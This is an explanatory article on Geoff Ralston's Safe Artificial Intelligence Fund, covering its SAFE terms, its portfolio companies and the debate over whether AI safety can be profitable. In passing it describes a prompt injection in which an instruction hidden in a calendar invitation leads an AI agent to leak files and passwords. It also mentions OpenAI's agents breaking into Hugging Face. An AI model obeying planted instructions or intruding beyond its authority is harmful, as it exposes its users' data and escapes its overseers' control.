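# Geoff Ralston's Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund and investing in AI safety startups

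## Geoff Ralston's career and how the fund invests

The Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund (SAIF, or the Safe AI Fund) is a small American venture capital fund that invests in young companies working on the safety and security of artificial intelligence. Geoff Ralston, a software engineer and investor who was president of Y Combinator from 2019 to 2022, announced it on 17 April 2025. Y Combinator, or YC, is a Silicon Valley firm that gives new companies money and coaching in return for a share in them, and Ralston's fund does much the same in a single field. It invests $100,000 in an early-stage company, and Ralston offers the founders weekly advice.

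### Ralston's career

Ralston studied computer science at Dartmouth and Stanford. He was vice-president of engineering at Four11, where, according to EdSurge's *Geoff Ralston*, he led the creation of RocketMail, one of the first email services to run in a web browser. Yahoo bought Four11 in 1997 and turned RocketMail into Yahoo Mail. Ralston stayed at Yahoo until 2006, where he ran the communications business and finished as chief product officer. From 2007 he was chief executive of Lala, a cloud music startup that Apple bought in December 2009. The biographies differ on small points. INSEAD's *Geoff Ralston* puts the Lala sale in 2010, and Ohanian (2012), in *Welcome Geoff*, calls Ralston the founder of Four11, which EdSurge does not.

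The part of Ralston's career that shaped the fund began in 2011, when he co-founded Imagine K12, an accelerator for education technology. An accelerator gives very young companies, usually several at a time, a modest sum and a period of intensive coaching in return for a small stake in each. Most accelerators are modeled on Y Combinator (YC). According to eChai Ventures' *Starting Up*, YC invests as soon as it accepts a company, then runs an in-person batch in San Francisco where its partners work with the founders. Y Combinator (2018) put its usual stake at 7% of the company. Small stakes can become valuable together. Dartmouth's *Sometimes You Need to Push Yourself and Take Chances* counts more than 3,000 companies that had passed through YC, including Airbnb, Dropbox and DoorDash, with a combined value above $350 billion in early 2021.

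According to his biographies, Ralston became a partner at YC in 2011, though YC didn't announce it until January 2012. He continued to run Imagine K12 until it merged with YC in 2016, and he was YC's president from early 2019 to the end of 2022. INSEAD credits him with over 100 personal investments in startups and with Angelcalc, a free program that calculates who will own how much of a company once early investments turn into shares. He therefore knows the paperwork of early investing unusually well, and the fund's terms are all standard.

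After leaving YC, Ralston travelled to give talks on startups but ended up talking about AI. TIME's *Geoff Ralston* (2026), a profile from its list of influential people in AI, quotes him on why he then started a fund: "I worked at YC for 12 years. I kind of have a hammer."

### The launch and the money behind it

Ralston introduced the fund in *Accelerating Safely*, describing it as "a small, focused effort" to help founders whose products make powerful AI safer. The fund backs businesses rather than charities, a choice he defends in *How profits can drive AI safety*.

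The fund's starting year is uncertain. TIME gives 2025, while Superscout's investor directory entry, *SAIF (Safe AI Fund)*, gives 2024. Both could be right if Ralston set the fund up some months before announcing it in April 2025, but no known filing or statement from him confirms either year.

TIME reports that Ralston launched the fund with his own money. At the time, he declined to disclose its size, its backers or the number of startups he planned to invest in, according to McKay, in *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups*, so it is unclear whether anyone else has put money in. *A Guide to Seed Fundraising* (Ralston, 2016) makes the usual distinction between angels, who invest their own money on their own terms, and venture capitalists, who invest other people's. Knowing whether the fund has outside money would help show what it is for, because an investor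 can accept poor returns on his own money for the sake of a cause, but normally owes other people an attempt at profit when he invests theirs.

Ralston never gave the fund's size, but some summaries state one. Slidebean, a newsletter for startups, announced "a $10M fund" and a few paragraphs later called the fund's size a mystery. The $10 million is a term in the fund's contract with each startup, not the amount the fund holds. Venture Daily Digest, another newsletter, interpreted it correctly. TIME counts nearly 30 investments, which at $100,000 each would total a little under $3 million. That is a rough minimum for the fund's size, and it excludes any further money the fund may have put into the same companies.

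The fund's name also causes confusion because it has the same initials as the Safe AI Forum, a separate non-profit that runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety (*Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, 2025).

### How the $100,000 turns into shares

The fund invests through a SAFE, or "simple agreement for future equity", and its name is a pun on the contract. Carolynn Levy created the SAFE at Y Combinator in 2013. According to Y Combinator's *The SAFE*, an investor pays now and receives shares later, when the company next sells shares at a fixed price. A SAFE carries no interest and has no repayment date, so it is not a loan. It is attractive because nobody has to decide immediately what a company with two founders and a prototype is worth. Ralston wrote in his 2016 guide that no formula can determine this.

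The parties do have to agree on a valuation cap, the highest company value at which the SAFE turns into shares. SAIF's cap is $10 million. If later investors value the company at more than that, SAIF still gets its shares as though the company were worth $10 million.

Whether the cap is "post-money" affects the sum. A post-money cap counts all the money a company has raised on SAFEs but none of the money from the share sale that follows. McKay's launch report gives only "a $10 million cap". Superscout and Granted, a directory of funding opportunities, both call it post-money, and Y Combinator's *Download the Safe* shows that YC's standard forms for American companies are now all post-money. The cap is very likely post-money, though the evidence comes from the directories and YC's usual practice, not from anything Ralston has published.

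On that reading the stake before the next round is simply the investment divided by the cap:

$100,000 ÷ $10,000,000 = 1%

In a company with 9.9 million shares and no other SAFEs, SAIF's 1% comes to 100,000 new shares at $1 each, bringing the total to 10 million. If new investors value the company at $20 million before their own money goes in, they pay $2 a share, and their $5 million buys 2.5 million shares. SAIF then holds 100,000 of 12.5 million shares, or 0.8%. Its stake is worth $200,000, twice what the fund paid.

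Y Combinator's *Quick Start Guide* and the longer user guide attached to it explain that a SAFE converts either at the cap or at the new investors' price, whichever yields more shares. Suppose the new investors value the company at only $5 million, which is below the cap. They pay about 50 cents a share, so SAIF converts at that price instead of $1. Its $100,000 then buys 2% of the company. If the new investors add $1.25 million, SAIF's share falls to 1.6%, which on paper is worth the $100,000 it invested. The founders have given up twice as much of the company as they expected.

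In each row below the new investors buy a fifth of the company, and the company sets aside no new shares for staff.

| Company's value before the new money | New money | SAIF's stake before | SAIF's stake after | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $1.25 million | 2% | 1.6% | $100,000 |
| $10 million | $2.5 million | 1% | 0.8% | $100,000 |
| $20 million | $5 million | 1% | 0.8% | $200,000 |
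| $40 million | $10 million | 1% | 0.8% | $400,000 |

Real rounds are more complicated, mostly because new investors usually want the company to reserve shares for future employees, and those shares dilute the SAFE as well. In one of YC's examples, an investor entitled to 5% ends up with 3.28% after a round that sells a quarter of the company and enlarges the employee pool. The pool also lowers the price of every share, so a SAFE can convert at the new investors' price even when the valuation is slightly above the cap. All these values are on paper. If a buyer acquires the startup before any such round, SAIF receives the greater of its $100,000 and what its shares at the cap would fetch, provided the sale raises enough to pay it. If the startup closes, SAIF can claim its $100,000 only after the creditors are paid, and a failed software company seldom has much left.

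Post-money SAFEs do not dilute one another, which suits a fund whose companies often hope to enter YC, since YC also invests through SAFEs. If a startup took SAIF's investment and then sold YC the 7% that was standard in 2018, it would have sold 8% in total, all from the founders' side. SAIF would keep its 1% until the next priced round.

### What the founders get besides money

SAIF's $100,000 investment is meant to carry a company to its seed round, the first substantial sale of shares (or of rights to shares, such as SAFEs) to investors. In 2016 Ralston estimated the full cost of a Silicon Valley engineer at about $15,000 a month. At that rate, $100,000 would pay for one engineer for less than seven months. He also noted that most first rounds at the time were around $600,000.

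Much of the fund's help therefore has to come from coaching. Ralston promised to be "hands-on with each startup" and to hold weekly office hours to help founders set priorities, raise seed capital and reach product-market fit, the point at which enough customers want a product for the company to grow. McKay also mentions coaching for YC applications and introductions to Ralston's network of investors. *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund*, a listing on the Effective Altruism website, also includes introductions to possible corporate partners. Most of the companies are American, according to Granted, but the fund will consider others.

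McKay reads all this as a stepping stone to an accelerator, and that seems right. Ralston will prepare a company for YC or for seed investors, and others will supply the larger sums. His time is the scarce resource, since the hour a week he originally promised each company would fill most of a working week now that there are nearly 30, and he can hardly keep that up for all of them at once. The size of SAIF's cheque is unremarkable beside that of an ordinary angel investor, who in Ralston's 2016 account might put in anything from $25,000 to $100,000 or more, so a founder's reason to choose SAIF is access to someone who ran YC.

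### What the fund counts as safety

In *Accelerating Safely* Ralston named six kinds of product that he would like to see:

- much better information security
- ways for consumers to spot disinformation
- tools that improve the alignment or interpretability of advanced models
- superhuman forecasting
- early warning of biological threats and new pathogens
- better tools for negotiating trade deals and treaties

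Only the third concerns the inside of an AI system. Alignment means making a system pursue what its developers and users intend. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model and why it produces its outputs. Much of the work on both concerns models from frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI.

The other items are much broader. An early-warning system for pathogens protects people whether or not AI had any part in making the pathogen. Forecasting and negotiation tools would be uses of AI, and they belong on the list only if one thinks that better-informed governments will handle the technology better. That view is reasonable, but it makes "safety" cover almost anything that might help a society cope with rapid change. Ralston was open about this, writing that the fund was interested in anything "related to AI safety and / or security" and was "open on domain"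 but "very selective on people and ideas". Later descriptions are broader still. McKay lists tools for regulatory compliance, and Superscout includes educational products meant to build social and emotional resilience. An outsider therefore can't infer much from a company's place in the portfolio about whether it works on the dangers that alignment researchers worry about most.

The one stated exclusion from this broad range is fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The rule does not appear in *Accelerating Safely*, but Superscout records it as an explicit policy, and Venture Daily Digest reported in the week of the launch that the fund would avoid autonomous weapons. Slidebean reported a wider ban that also covered technology enabling biological weapons, with an exception for products designed to stop such weapons.

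## The argument that AI safety can be a profitable business

SAIF makes sense as a venture fund only if companies can earn money by making AI safer. Ralston argued that they can in *How profits can drive AI safety*, an opinion essay published on 21 November 2025, seven months after the fund's launch, by Transformer (2025), an online publication about AI policy. At the time, "safety" had become a dirty word in Silicon Valley, and anyone who worried about it risked being dismissed as an enemy of progress. Ralston proposes to change that attitude by making safety profitable.

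### The steps of the argument

Put in order, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Customers, business partners and regulators accept a powerful technology on a large scale only when they trust it.
2. They will not trust AI for long unless someone reduces its risks, so AI's growth will stall without safety.
3. Startups can build products that reduce those risks, and sell them.
4. Some of these startups will be good investments, so investors will fund them for the returns, whatever they think about safety.
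5. Once people are making money from safety, Silicon Valley will stop treating it as a brake.

Trust and safety are less closely linked than Ralston suggests. People can trust an unsafe product, and a company that wants to be trusted can pay for a certificate or an advertising campaign instead of a safer system. His argument holds only if customers can tell safe products from unsafe ones.

Ralston also combines two claims: a modest one, that some safety products can make money, and a more ambitious one, that safety "will not scale through philanthropy or regulation alone" and has to become part of the AI economy. He asks whether safety companies can become profitable and lasting businesses, and answers, "They must." His answer explains why he wants them to succeed but gives no evidence that they will. The modest claim could be true even if the best-selling products did little to reduce the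 worst dangers.

### What buyers paid for in 2026

A year after the essay, the modest claim looks right, at least for security. Most of the demand concerns AI agents, programs that use a model to plan and then act through other software with little supervision. *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million* (Otto, 2026) reports that the network company F5 agreed in December 2026 to buy Zenity, which secures such agents. F5's chief product officer described the sort of attack that worries its customers. Someone hides an instruction in a calendar invitation, the agent reads and obeys it, and files and passwords leak even though the agent had permission for every step. Zenity's software works out what each agent is supposed to do and what it can access, then restricts it. F5's equipment can block the hidden instruction as it crosses the network.

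Cyera agreed in July to buy Oasis Security for about $1 billion, more than F5 paid in its deal. Dina (2026), in *Cyera buys Oasis Security for $1bn to police AI agents*, called it the biggest deal in agent security up to then. In June, SailPoint had bought Entro for a reported $200 million (Deutscher, 2026, *SailPoint acquires AI agent security startup Entro for reported $200M*). Frontier labs also buy such companies. Anthropic acquired Opaque Systems, whose technology lets AI systems work on sensitive data while the hardware keeps it protected (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*).

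Younger companies have also raised money. AIR Security launched with $50 million for a firewall that checks the add-ons AI agents use, according to Townsend (2026) in *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*. Insurance startups have raised less. The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), which SAIF has backed, has raised $40 million, according to the consultant Neely (2026) in *AIUC $40m*. Harbor, a newer company in the same business, has raised $10 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026).

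Ralston was also right that other investors had the same idea. *AI Safety & Entrepreneurship v1.0* (Leong, 2025), a directory published the month SAIF launched, lists eight other venture investors and networks interested in the field.

Purchase prices and funding rounds show what buyers and investors expect, but they are weaker evidence of profit. An early investor can do very well from a $700 million sale of a company that never made a profit. Nearly all of this money went into protecting businesses from attackers and from their own AI agents' mistakes, so it is much weaker evidence of demand for tools that would stop a very capable model from deceiving its developers.

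### Aviation and cybersecurity

Ralston supports the ambitious claim with two comparisons, the first of which is to flying. He writes that about five billion passengers boarded aircraft in the year before the essay without a second thought, because decades of innovation and careful work had made a risky act routine. He doesn't discuss who made the airlines do that work.

The ground proximity warning system is a good example of a safety product that made money for the company that invented it but needed regulation to become standard. In the late 1960s Donald Bateman, an engineer at an avionics company, developed the device to warn crews who were about to fly a working aircraft into a hillside they could not see. Some airlines bought it. Then in December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, and the Federal Aviation Administration made the device compulsory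 on large American airliners.

A company would have struggled to sell accident investigation, because public investigators publish their findings and every airline can use them, whether or not it helped pay for them. Liability also puts pressure on airlines, since they have to compensate passengers and their families. It is probably impossible to divide the credit for safer flying between these causes, but private sales account for only part of it. Airlines also have an incentive that AI developers may lack. Most people who die in a crash are the airline's own customers and crew, so an airline with a bad record loses passengers.

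Ralston thinks cybersecurity is the closer parallel. He values the industry at $300 billion and argues that it made the internet economy possible. Whether a company will spend on security depends on who bears the loss. A company hit by ransomware, software that locks its files until it pays, suffers most of the damage itself, so it will spend to prevent an attack. When personal data is stolen, much of the harm can fall on the people it describes. Hackers who broke into the credit bureau Equifax in 2017 took records on about 147 million people, most of whom had never chosen to do business with it. In a settlement with American regulators, Equifax later agreed to pay at least $575 million, or about $4 per person affected.

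Lawmakers can make whoever is able to prevent a loss bear it. American law limits a credit-card holder's liability for fraudulent charges to $50, so banks and merchants bear the rest and have good reason to buy fraud detection. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*, an essay that sides with Ralston, acknowledges the law's role more openly than he does. It argues that companies act on safety because of lawsuits, fines and nervous investors, and that AI policy would add to this pressure and make the market grow faster. Its examples include Character.AI, a chatbot company that announced new safety features only after bereaved families sued. On this view, regulation creates much of the demand for safety products, so it is odd to present the market as a remedy for regulation's limits.

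It is hard to say whether spending on cybersecurity has reduced harm. Losses reported to the FBI's internet crime centre rose from $1.4 billion in 2017 to $16.6 billion in 2024. Much of that was investment fraud and email scams, more of life had moved online, and losses might have been far worse without the industry. Still, a security industry can grow and reward its investors while harm also grows, so its revenue is not a reliable measure of safety.

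### Whose losses a customer will pay to prevent

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. Suppose a company runs an AI agent with a 1% chance each year of a serious failure. The failure would cost the company $5 million and strangers $500 million. On average, then, the company loses $50,000 a year and strangers lose $5 million. Two monitoring products are on sale:

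| | Basic monitor | Thorough monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Price per year | $20,000 | $1 million |
| Chance of failure after purchase | 0.5% | 0% |
| Average saving to the company | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| Average saving to strangers | $2.5 million | $5 million |

The company buys the basic monitor and gains $5,000. It won't buy the thorough one because that would leave it $950,000 worse off, even though everyone combined would gain about $4 million a year.

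Making the company liable for the whole $505 million helps only if it can pay. If its assets are worth $50 million, that is the most it can lose, and avoiding a 1% chance of losing it is worth $500,000 a year, half the thorough monitor's price. Requiring the company to carry insurance could close some of the gap. Neely expects insurance to discipline companies faster than any policy framework, because insurers put a price on each risk, and he advises executives to ask what their insurer has excluded. But insurers have a strong reason to exclude any risk that could bankrupt them.

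So markets should do reasonably well at preventing leaks of company files, agents deleting a customer's database and fraud that the company itself has to pay for. They should do less well with harm to outsiders who would struggle to prove their case in court, and badly with an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes its developers' control, where almost all the victims would be outsiders and nobody could compensate them. Manifund's *Don't default to nonprofit*, an essay by a charity that runs a funding platform, says that businesses earn money only from "excludable goods for users who can pay". A good is excludable if the seller can withhold it from people who haven't paid. A seller can withhold software that monitors a customer's agents, but not a lower chance of human extinction, which benefits everyone.

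Ralston accepts much of this. Near the end of his essay he names three dangers that are "unlikely to yield to purely profit-driven solutions": misaligned systems that threaten human existence, authoritarian governments made permanent by surveillance, and societies that break down because people no longer agree on what is real. For these he wants public investment, international cooperation and sustained research into alignment and governance. This is a large concession. It excludes the dangers that much of the field regards as most important, and narrows the ambitious claim to something like the view that markets are also needed.

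The same table contains a better case for Ralston. The company paid for $25,000 of protection and unintentionally gave strangers protection worth a hundred times as much. Marius Hobbhahn builds on effects of this kind in *The case for AGI safety products*. He leads Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Companies already pay for access controls to keep out hostile people, and the same controls would restrain a hostile AI. A working method for reading a model's internal workings would be equally useful to a bank and an alignment researcher. Hobbhahn acknowledges that his case depends on solutions to today's commercial problems transferring to future systems capable of automating AI research. If the transfer is weak, building a product is a distraction. He thinks monitoring is the most likely to succeed, but says nobody has yet verified this in practice.

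### Objections from people who want safer AI

Hobbhahn also warns that founders may end up "getting pulled sideways". A startup might build safety tests for frontier labs, then find that the labs also want capability tests and training environments, which pay better. Or it might find the labs too small a market and turn to ordinary businesses with ordinary problems. Founders can plausibly justify each step, for example by saying that the extra revenue will pay for safety work later. Kat Woods, in *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org*, argues that grants "slightly distort" a founder's incentives while customers "massively distort" them, because customers mostly want immediate improvements to their own lives. Woods advises founders to try a non-profit first. A startup that drifts has an obvious market in business security and compliance. When the software company Anaconda bought Enkrypt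 AI in August 2026, it was adding security, governance and compliance features for business customers, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026).

Mawby and Landes (2026), in *AI safety needs startups*, concede that "Markets are terrible at pricing safety" but still defend startups. They argue that researchers on grants also have distorted incentives, and can spend years on the wrong problem because they only have to persuade funders and one another. A startup working on the wrong problem learns this when it runs out of customers. They even count some drift from the original mission as a benefit when that mission was a poor one. The argument is fair for tools whose worth customers can judge, but it applies poorly to theoretical alignment research and most governance work, where a founder can't infer from a lack of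 customers whether the work matters. Hobbhahn would keep both kinds of work out of companies.

Company structures don't offer much protection either. Many AI startups register as public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests, but Manifund doubts that the law does much to enforce that purpose. Weiss (2026) argues in a law journal that company structures meant to put safety first overlook informal control, among other things.

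A more troubling objection is that safety products may speed up the deployment of dangerous systems. Ralston expects this effect, writing that investors who back safety startups for the returns will, as a side effect, "enable the adoption that accelerationists take for granted". If a monitor halves the risk from each agent but persuades companies to run three times as many, the total risk rises by half. One reader of Hobbhahn's essay, who was considering building monitors, asked whether companies would deploy less AI if nobody sold monitors. Hobbhahn replied that good monitors probably would make commercial AI more useful, but were very unlikely to advance the most capable models, which hundreds of people at the labs already work on full-time. A critic of Mawby and Landes went further and called AI's unreliability "an important brake". The reply was that labs race for money and national security,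 and would continue with or without outside safety tools.

Both replies are plausible, but neither is backed by measurements. They are most convincing for a product such as a leak detector that a bank installs around an existing model, and weaker for a technique that lets a lab release or train a system it would otherwise have held back. Someone worried about careless use of today's agents should welcome the leak detector, but someone who thinks the danger is the next generation of models may see it as another source of revenue for the companies building them.

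The label "safety" can also mislead. Customers can't easily check whether a monitor would catch a rare and deceptive failure, so a bad product may sell as well as a good one for years. The label can be just as unreliable when applied to a whole company. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* acknowledges the standard counterexample, OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a non-profit committed to safety, created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and by 2024 had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing. In the discussion of Mawby and Landes's essay, a defender of startups replied that there were too few such examples to prove a pattern, and that Anthropic had at least used its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Insurance is a more practical answer for products, because an insurer that pays when an approved system fails has a reason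 to test it properly, unlike an adviser paid only for a certificate.

Donors might still do better than investors on the worst risks. Mawby and Landes argue for investors largely because they have more money. They put venture investment in AI at about $190 billion in 2025, and note that one startup raised $180 million in a single round, roughly what some of the largest AI safety grantmakers give in a year. The gap may shrink, since Alexander Berger, chief executive of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, expects new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Only some of that would go to AI safety, and the forecast depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public.

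Donors can also pay for work that should not depend on customers. Coefficient funds Redwood Research, one of the two outside groups that investigated after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Manifund is enthusiastic about companies, but says a watchdog for AI labs probably shouldn't take the labs' money.

Spending philanthropic money well is slow, though. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new funding could take years to use because there are too few grantmakers. (80,000 Hours is a careers charity whose main funder is Coefficient.) When Carol, its main author, posted *Don't default to nonprofit* on the Effective Altruism Forum, an employee of the grantmaker Longview replied that plentiful donations might soon make it easier than ever to start an ambitious non-profit. Austin Chen of Manifund answered that donors still wait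 for one another to give first, whereas venture investors compete to get into a deal. He suggested that large philanthropies act as the final customer by offering prizes for specific safety work after it is done, while investors pay the early costs. Startups would then have a buyer for some of the protection that strangers need but cannot purchase, provided the philanthropies could judge which work had reduced the risk.

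## What the fund has backed and what the record shows

SAIF had invested in nearly 30 companies by August 2026, but most are hard to identify. In his November 2025 essay, Ralston named three: Lucid Computing, the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) and Chimera Cybersecurity. He said the fund had also backed companies working on biological threats, identity checks, fact verification and data centre security. Superscout lists seven more companies, and the investor directory Fundable lists an eleventh, Glacis, on its page *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund*.

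Eight of the eleven names therefore appear only in directories, which are a weak source. Fundable lists just one investment by the fund. Superscout's list includes two companies that were unlikely to be selling shares at SAIF's $10 million cap when the fund launched in April 2025. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, dates from 2018, and Goodfire raised $50 million the month SAIF launched. Superscout may have counted some of Ralston's personal investments, or the fund may sometimes buy on other terms.

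| Risk | Companies and what they sell |
|---|---|
| AI agents that make mistakes or exceed their authority | AgentHub (simulated tests for agents), Archia (trustworthy agents), Astha AI (access control that checks every request an agent makes), Mission Control AI (tools for governing "synthetic workers"), AIUC (standards and insurance) |
| False claims about where AI runs, or which model is running | Lucid Computing |
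| Models that their own developers don't understand | Goodfire (interpretability) |
| Cyberattacks | Chimera Cybersecurity |
| False information and impersonation | NewsGuard, SureMark (protection against deepfakes) |

Fundable links Glacis to data governance and insurance technology, so Glacis probably belongs in the first row. Half of the companies in the table help businesses control their AI agents, which is the work that customers pay for. Goodfire is the only company in the table that studies the internal workings of models.

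### Lucid Computing

A customer who rents AI computing cannot see the machine it runs on, so they have to trust any promise the supplier makes in the contract, such as keeping data in the European Union or using a particular model. Lucid, a company of fifteen people, sells evidence of whether suppliers keep such promises. Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026) describes how the product works.

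The model runs inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't see or alter what happens there. The chip takes a digital fingerprint of the software loaded there and signs it with a secret key that never leaves the chip. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's public records. For each answer the model produces, Lucid issues a receipt called the "AI Passport", which records the model's identity, the results of any policy checks and the signed fingerprint.

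Lucid establishes a chip's location using "landmark" computers in known places. Systems of this kind usually time a signal to the chip and back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 km, so the chip is within 600 km of the landmark. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. One landmark is seldom enough. For example, the area within 600 km of Frankfurt includes Zurich, which is outside the EU.

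Lucid's receipts could help AI safety by showing that the model a lab released is the same one that passed a test for dangerous abilities, which outsiders can't confirm now. The receipts can't show that the test was any good, and they cover only chips registered with Lucid, so a secret data centre would go undetected. The guarantees are strongest when one operator controls the whole system, which is why Lucid also rents out its own computers.

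Governments are the most likely source of large-scale demand. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 there in 2024 and 2025. The Chip Security Act, as proposed, would require location checks on exported chips. Chipmakers seem to dislike the idea, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The Decoder reports that Nvidia, the largest chipmaker, has nevertheless built its own location check, which also times signals. Customers don't have to install it, so it won't catch smugglers, but a free tool from the manufacturer could still take business from Lucid.

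Lucid closed a $13 million seed round on 4 November 2026. It has its first commercial contracts, but its revenue comes from engineering work and renting out computers, which is weaker evidence of demand for its receipts than sales of the receipts would be. Nexithon Technologies found that Acheter-Louer.fr, a French property-media group, paid $249,992 for 0.24% of Lucid, which suggests a company valuation of about $104 million if investors take up the full round.

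If SAIF invested $100,000 on its standard terms and held 1% of Lucid before the round, its stake would have fallen to 0.875% when the new investors bought 12.5% of the company ($13 million out of $104 million). That stake would be worth about $900,000, nine times the original investment. The true figure could be well below this if Lucid also set aside shares for employees, and the gain is still unrealized.

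### The AI Underwriting Company and Chimera

AIUC addresses the worry a business may have that an AI agent answering its customers will promise refunds or leak personal data. AIUC has written a standard, AIUC-1, which sets out the controls a well-run agent should have and the tests it should pass. An auditor checks the agent against the standard, and an insurer can then offer cover for specified failures. The agent's maker normally pays, since a certificate helps it sell to cautious businesses.

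This creates the same conflict of interest as at credit-rating agencies, which are paid by the companies they rate, though the insurer's own exposure to claims reduces it. Insurance also generates data that could eventually show whether certification works. If 2% of uncertified agents caused a serious claim each year and certification halved the rate, an insurer would need about 2,300 agents in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference within a year. Even then, the difference might arise because careful companies, whose agents would have failed less often anyway, are the ones that seek certificates. No insurer will ever have enough claims to measure whether certification prevents disasters that happen once in decades.

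Chimera sells to small businesses, few of which can pay someone to watch their network overnight. Ralston describes the product in one sentence, as an AI-based system that defends these businesses against attacks in real time. Such systems generally learn what normal activity looks like and block whatever departs from it. Their value depends on how many attacks they catch and how often they block legitimate users, and Ralston gives neither figure for Chimera. At a firm with 2,000 logins a day, a false-alarm rate of only 0.1% would lock out two employees every day, and the owner might well turn the system off. Chimera protects ordinary business computers, so it counts as AI safety mainly because attackers now use AI too.

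### What the fund might earn

Thirty standard investments cost $3 million. Three later rounds that each sell a fifth of a company would reduce SAIF's 1% to about 0.5%. On that assumption, the fund recovers its $3 million if a single company sells for $600 million:

0.5% × $600 million = $3 million

This estimate leaves out the fund's expenses and any further investments. Returning the fund's money looks achievable at 2026 sale prices, though it might take eight or ten years. A 0.5% stake in Zenity would have brought in $3.5 million at F5's price, and three sales at Entro's reported $200 million each would also be enough. To triple its money, SAIF would need $1.8 billion in sales.

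Luck matters a great deal with so few companies. If each of the 30 had a one-in-30 chance of a $600 million sale, the fund would average one such sale but have a 36% chance of getting none.

Even an excellent return would not show whether anyone was safer. A buyer might pay $600 million for a startup's engineers or customer list, and SAIF would receive the same $3 million however well the product worked. Measuring the reduction in risk would require comparing how often a given harm occurs with and without the product, then subtracting any harm from systems that companies deployed only because they had the product.

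For some companies such tests would be fairly cheap. Outsiders could try to swap the model behind Lucid's receipts a hundred times and publish how many attempts Lucid caught. Lucid runs its own simulated attacks, but customers would have more reason to believe an independent test. Researchers could hide a flaw in a model and see whether investigators using Goodfire's methods found it more often than investigators without them. They could test Chimera by comparing break-ins at its customers with break-ins at similar firms.

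SAIF's own contribution is harder to isolate. Lucid also has money from Juniper Ventures, Lionheart Ventures and Halcyon Futures, which all have an interest in AI safety, and it might have found another $100,000 easily. Ralston's coaching could have mattered more than SAIF's money, but only the founders would know.

### Similar investors

Other investors in the field also report financial results more readily than safety results. Seldon Lab, a San Francisco accelerator started in early 2025, is the closest equivalent to SAIF, although it also publishes research. According to Longterm Wiki, Seldon claims that its companies have raised more than $10 million and sell to major AI developers. The claim about sales is more interesting because those developers are the customers best placed to reduce the largest risks. SAIF has released nothing comparable about its portfolio as a whole. Founders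 can find out the size of SAIF's investment and its cap before applying, whereas the wiki lists no terms for Seldon.

Lionheart runs a more conventional $25 million fund, split between AI safety and mental health. Its best-known holding is Anthropic, a frontier lab, so it can profit greatly from progress in the most capable models. SAIF's known companies, by contrast, mostly sell protection to the people who use those models.

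### The turn towards catastrophic risks

TIME reports that by the summer of 2026 Ralston's team had become "a little less optimistic" that it was making a difference, and that SAIF then began to focus more on catastrophic risks. The remit Ralston announced in 2025 was much broader.

TIME doesn't explain what caused the doubts, or which investments followed from the change. The team may have found a working market for products like those in the first row of the table, but concluded that these did little about the dangers it feared most. That would fit Ralston's 2025 essay, which concedes that profit alone won't deal with the gravest threats. The companies may also have been progressing more slowly than he had hoped. Either way, the admission counts in his favour, since venture investors seldom volunteer doubts about their own portfolios.

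The change was also less abrupt than it sounds. SAIF joined a programme for basic alignment research in July 2025, three months after the fund launched, and by November it was already backing companies that worked on biological threats. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs the research programme, which is called the Alignment Project. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists the Safe AI Fund among the original backers, alongside Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and several public bodies.

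The project started with just over £15 million and has since grown to £27 million. More than 800 applicants from 42 countries sought grants in the first round, and 60 received them. The average grant was at most £450,000, since 60 grants of that size would use the whole £27 million, and UK AISI also planned a second round.

UK AISI describes three of the projects. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. A group led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris is applying the theory of incentives to AI, including to the question of what a system should remember about its users. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability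 distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model it will produce. It is hard to imagine a customer for any of this work now, so grants are the sensible way to pay for it.

It is unclear how much SAIF contributed, if anything. UK AISI gives OpenAI's share, £5.6 million, but not SAIF's. When the Alignment Project launched, it offered researchers venture capital from private funders as well as grants and computing time, so SAIF could have joined as a prospective investor in any companies that came out of the research. Its presence on the list suggests an interest in alignment but is only weak evidence that it donated money.

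### The Bio Action Plan

Ralston's other venture outside the market is a non-profit he launched in 2026 to help develop the Bio Action Plan, which calls for $2.5 billion in philanthropy to defend against pathogens and pandemics. That is more than 800 times the cost of SAIF's standard investments. The plan is separate from the "action plan" that OpenAI published in June. It is also separate from Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, a government programme announced in October 2026, which has up to £300 million in public money and company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

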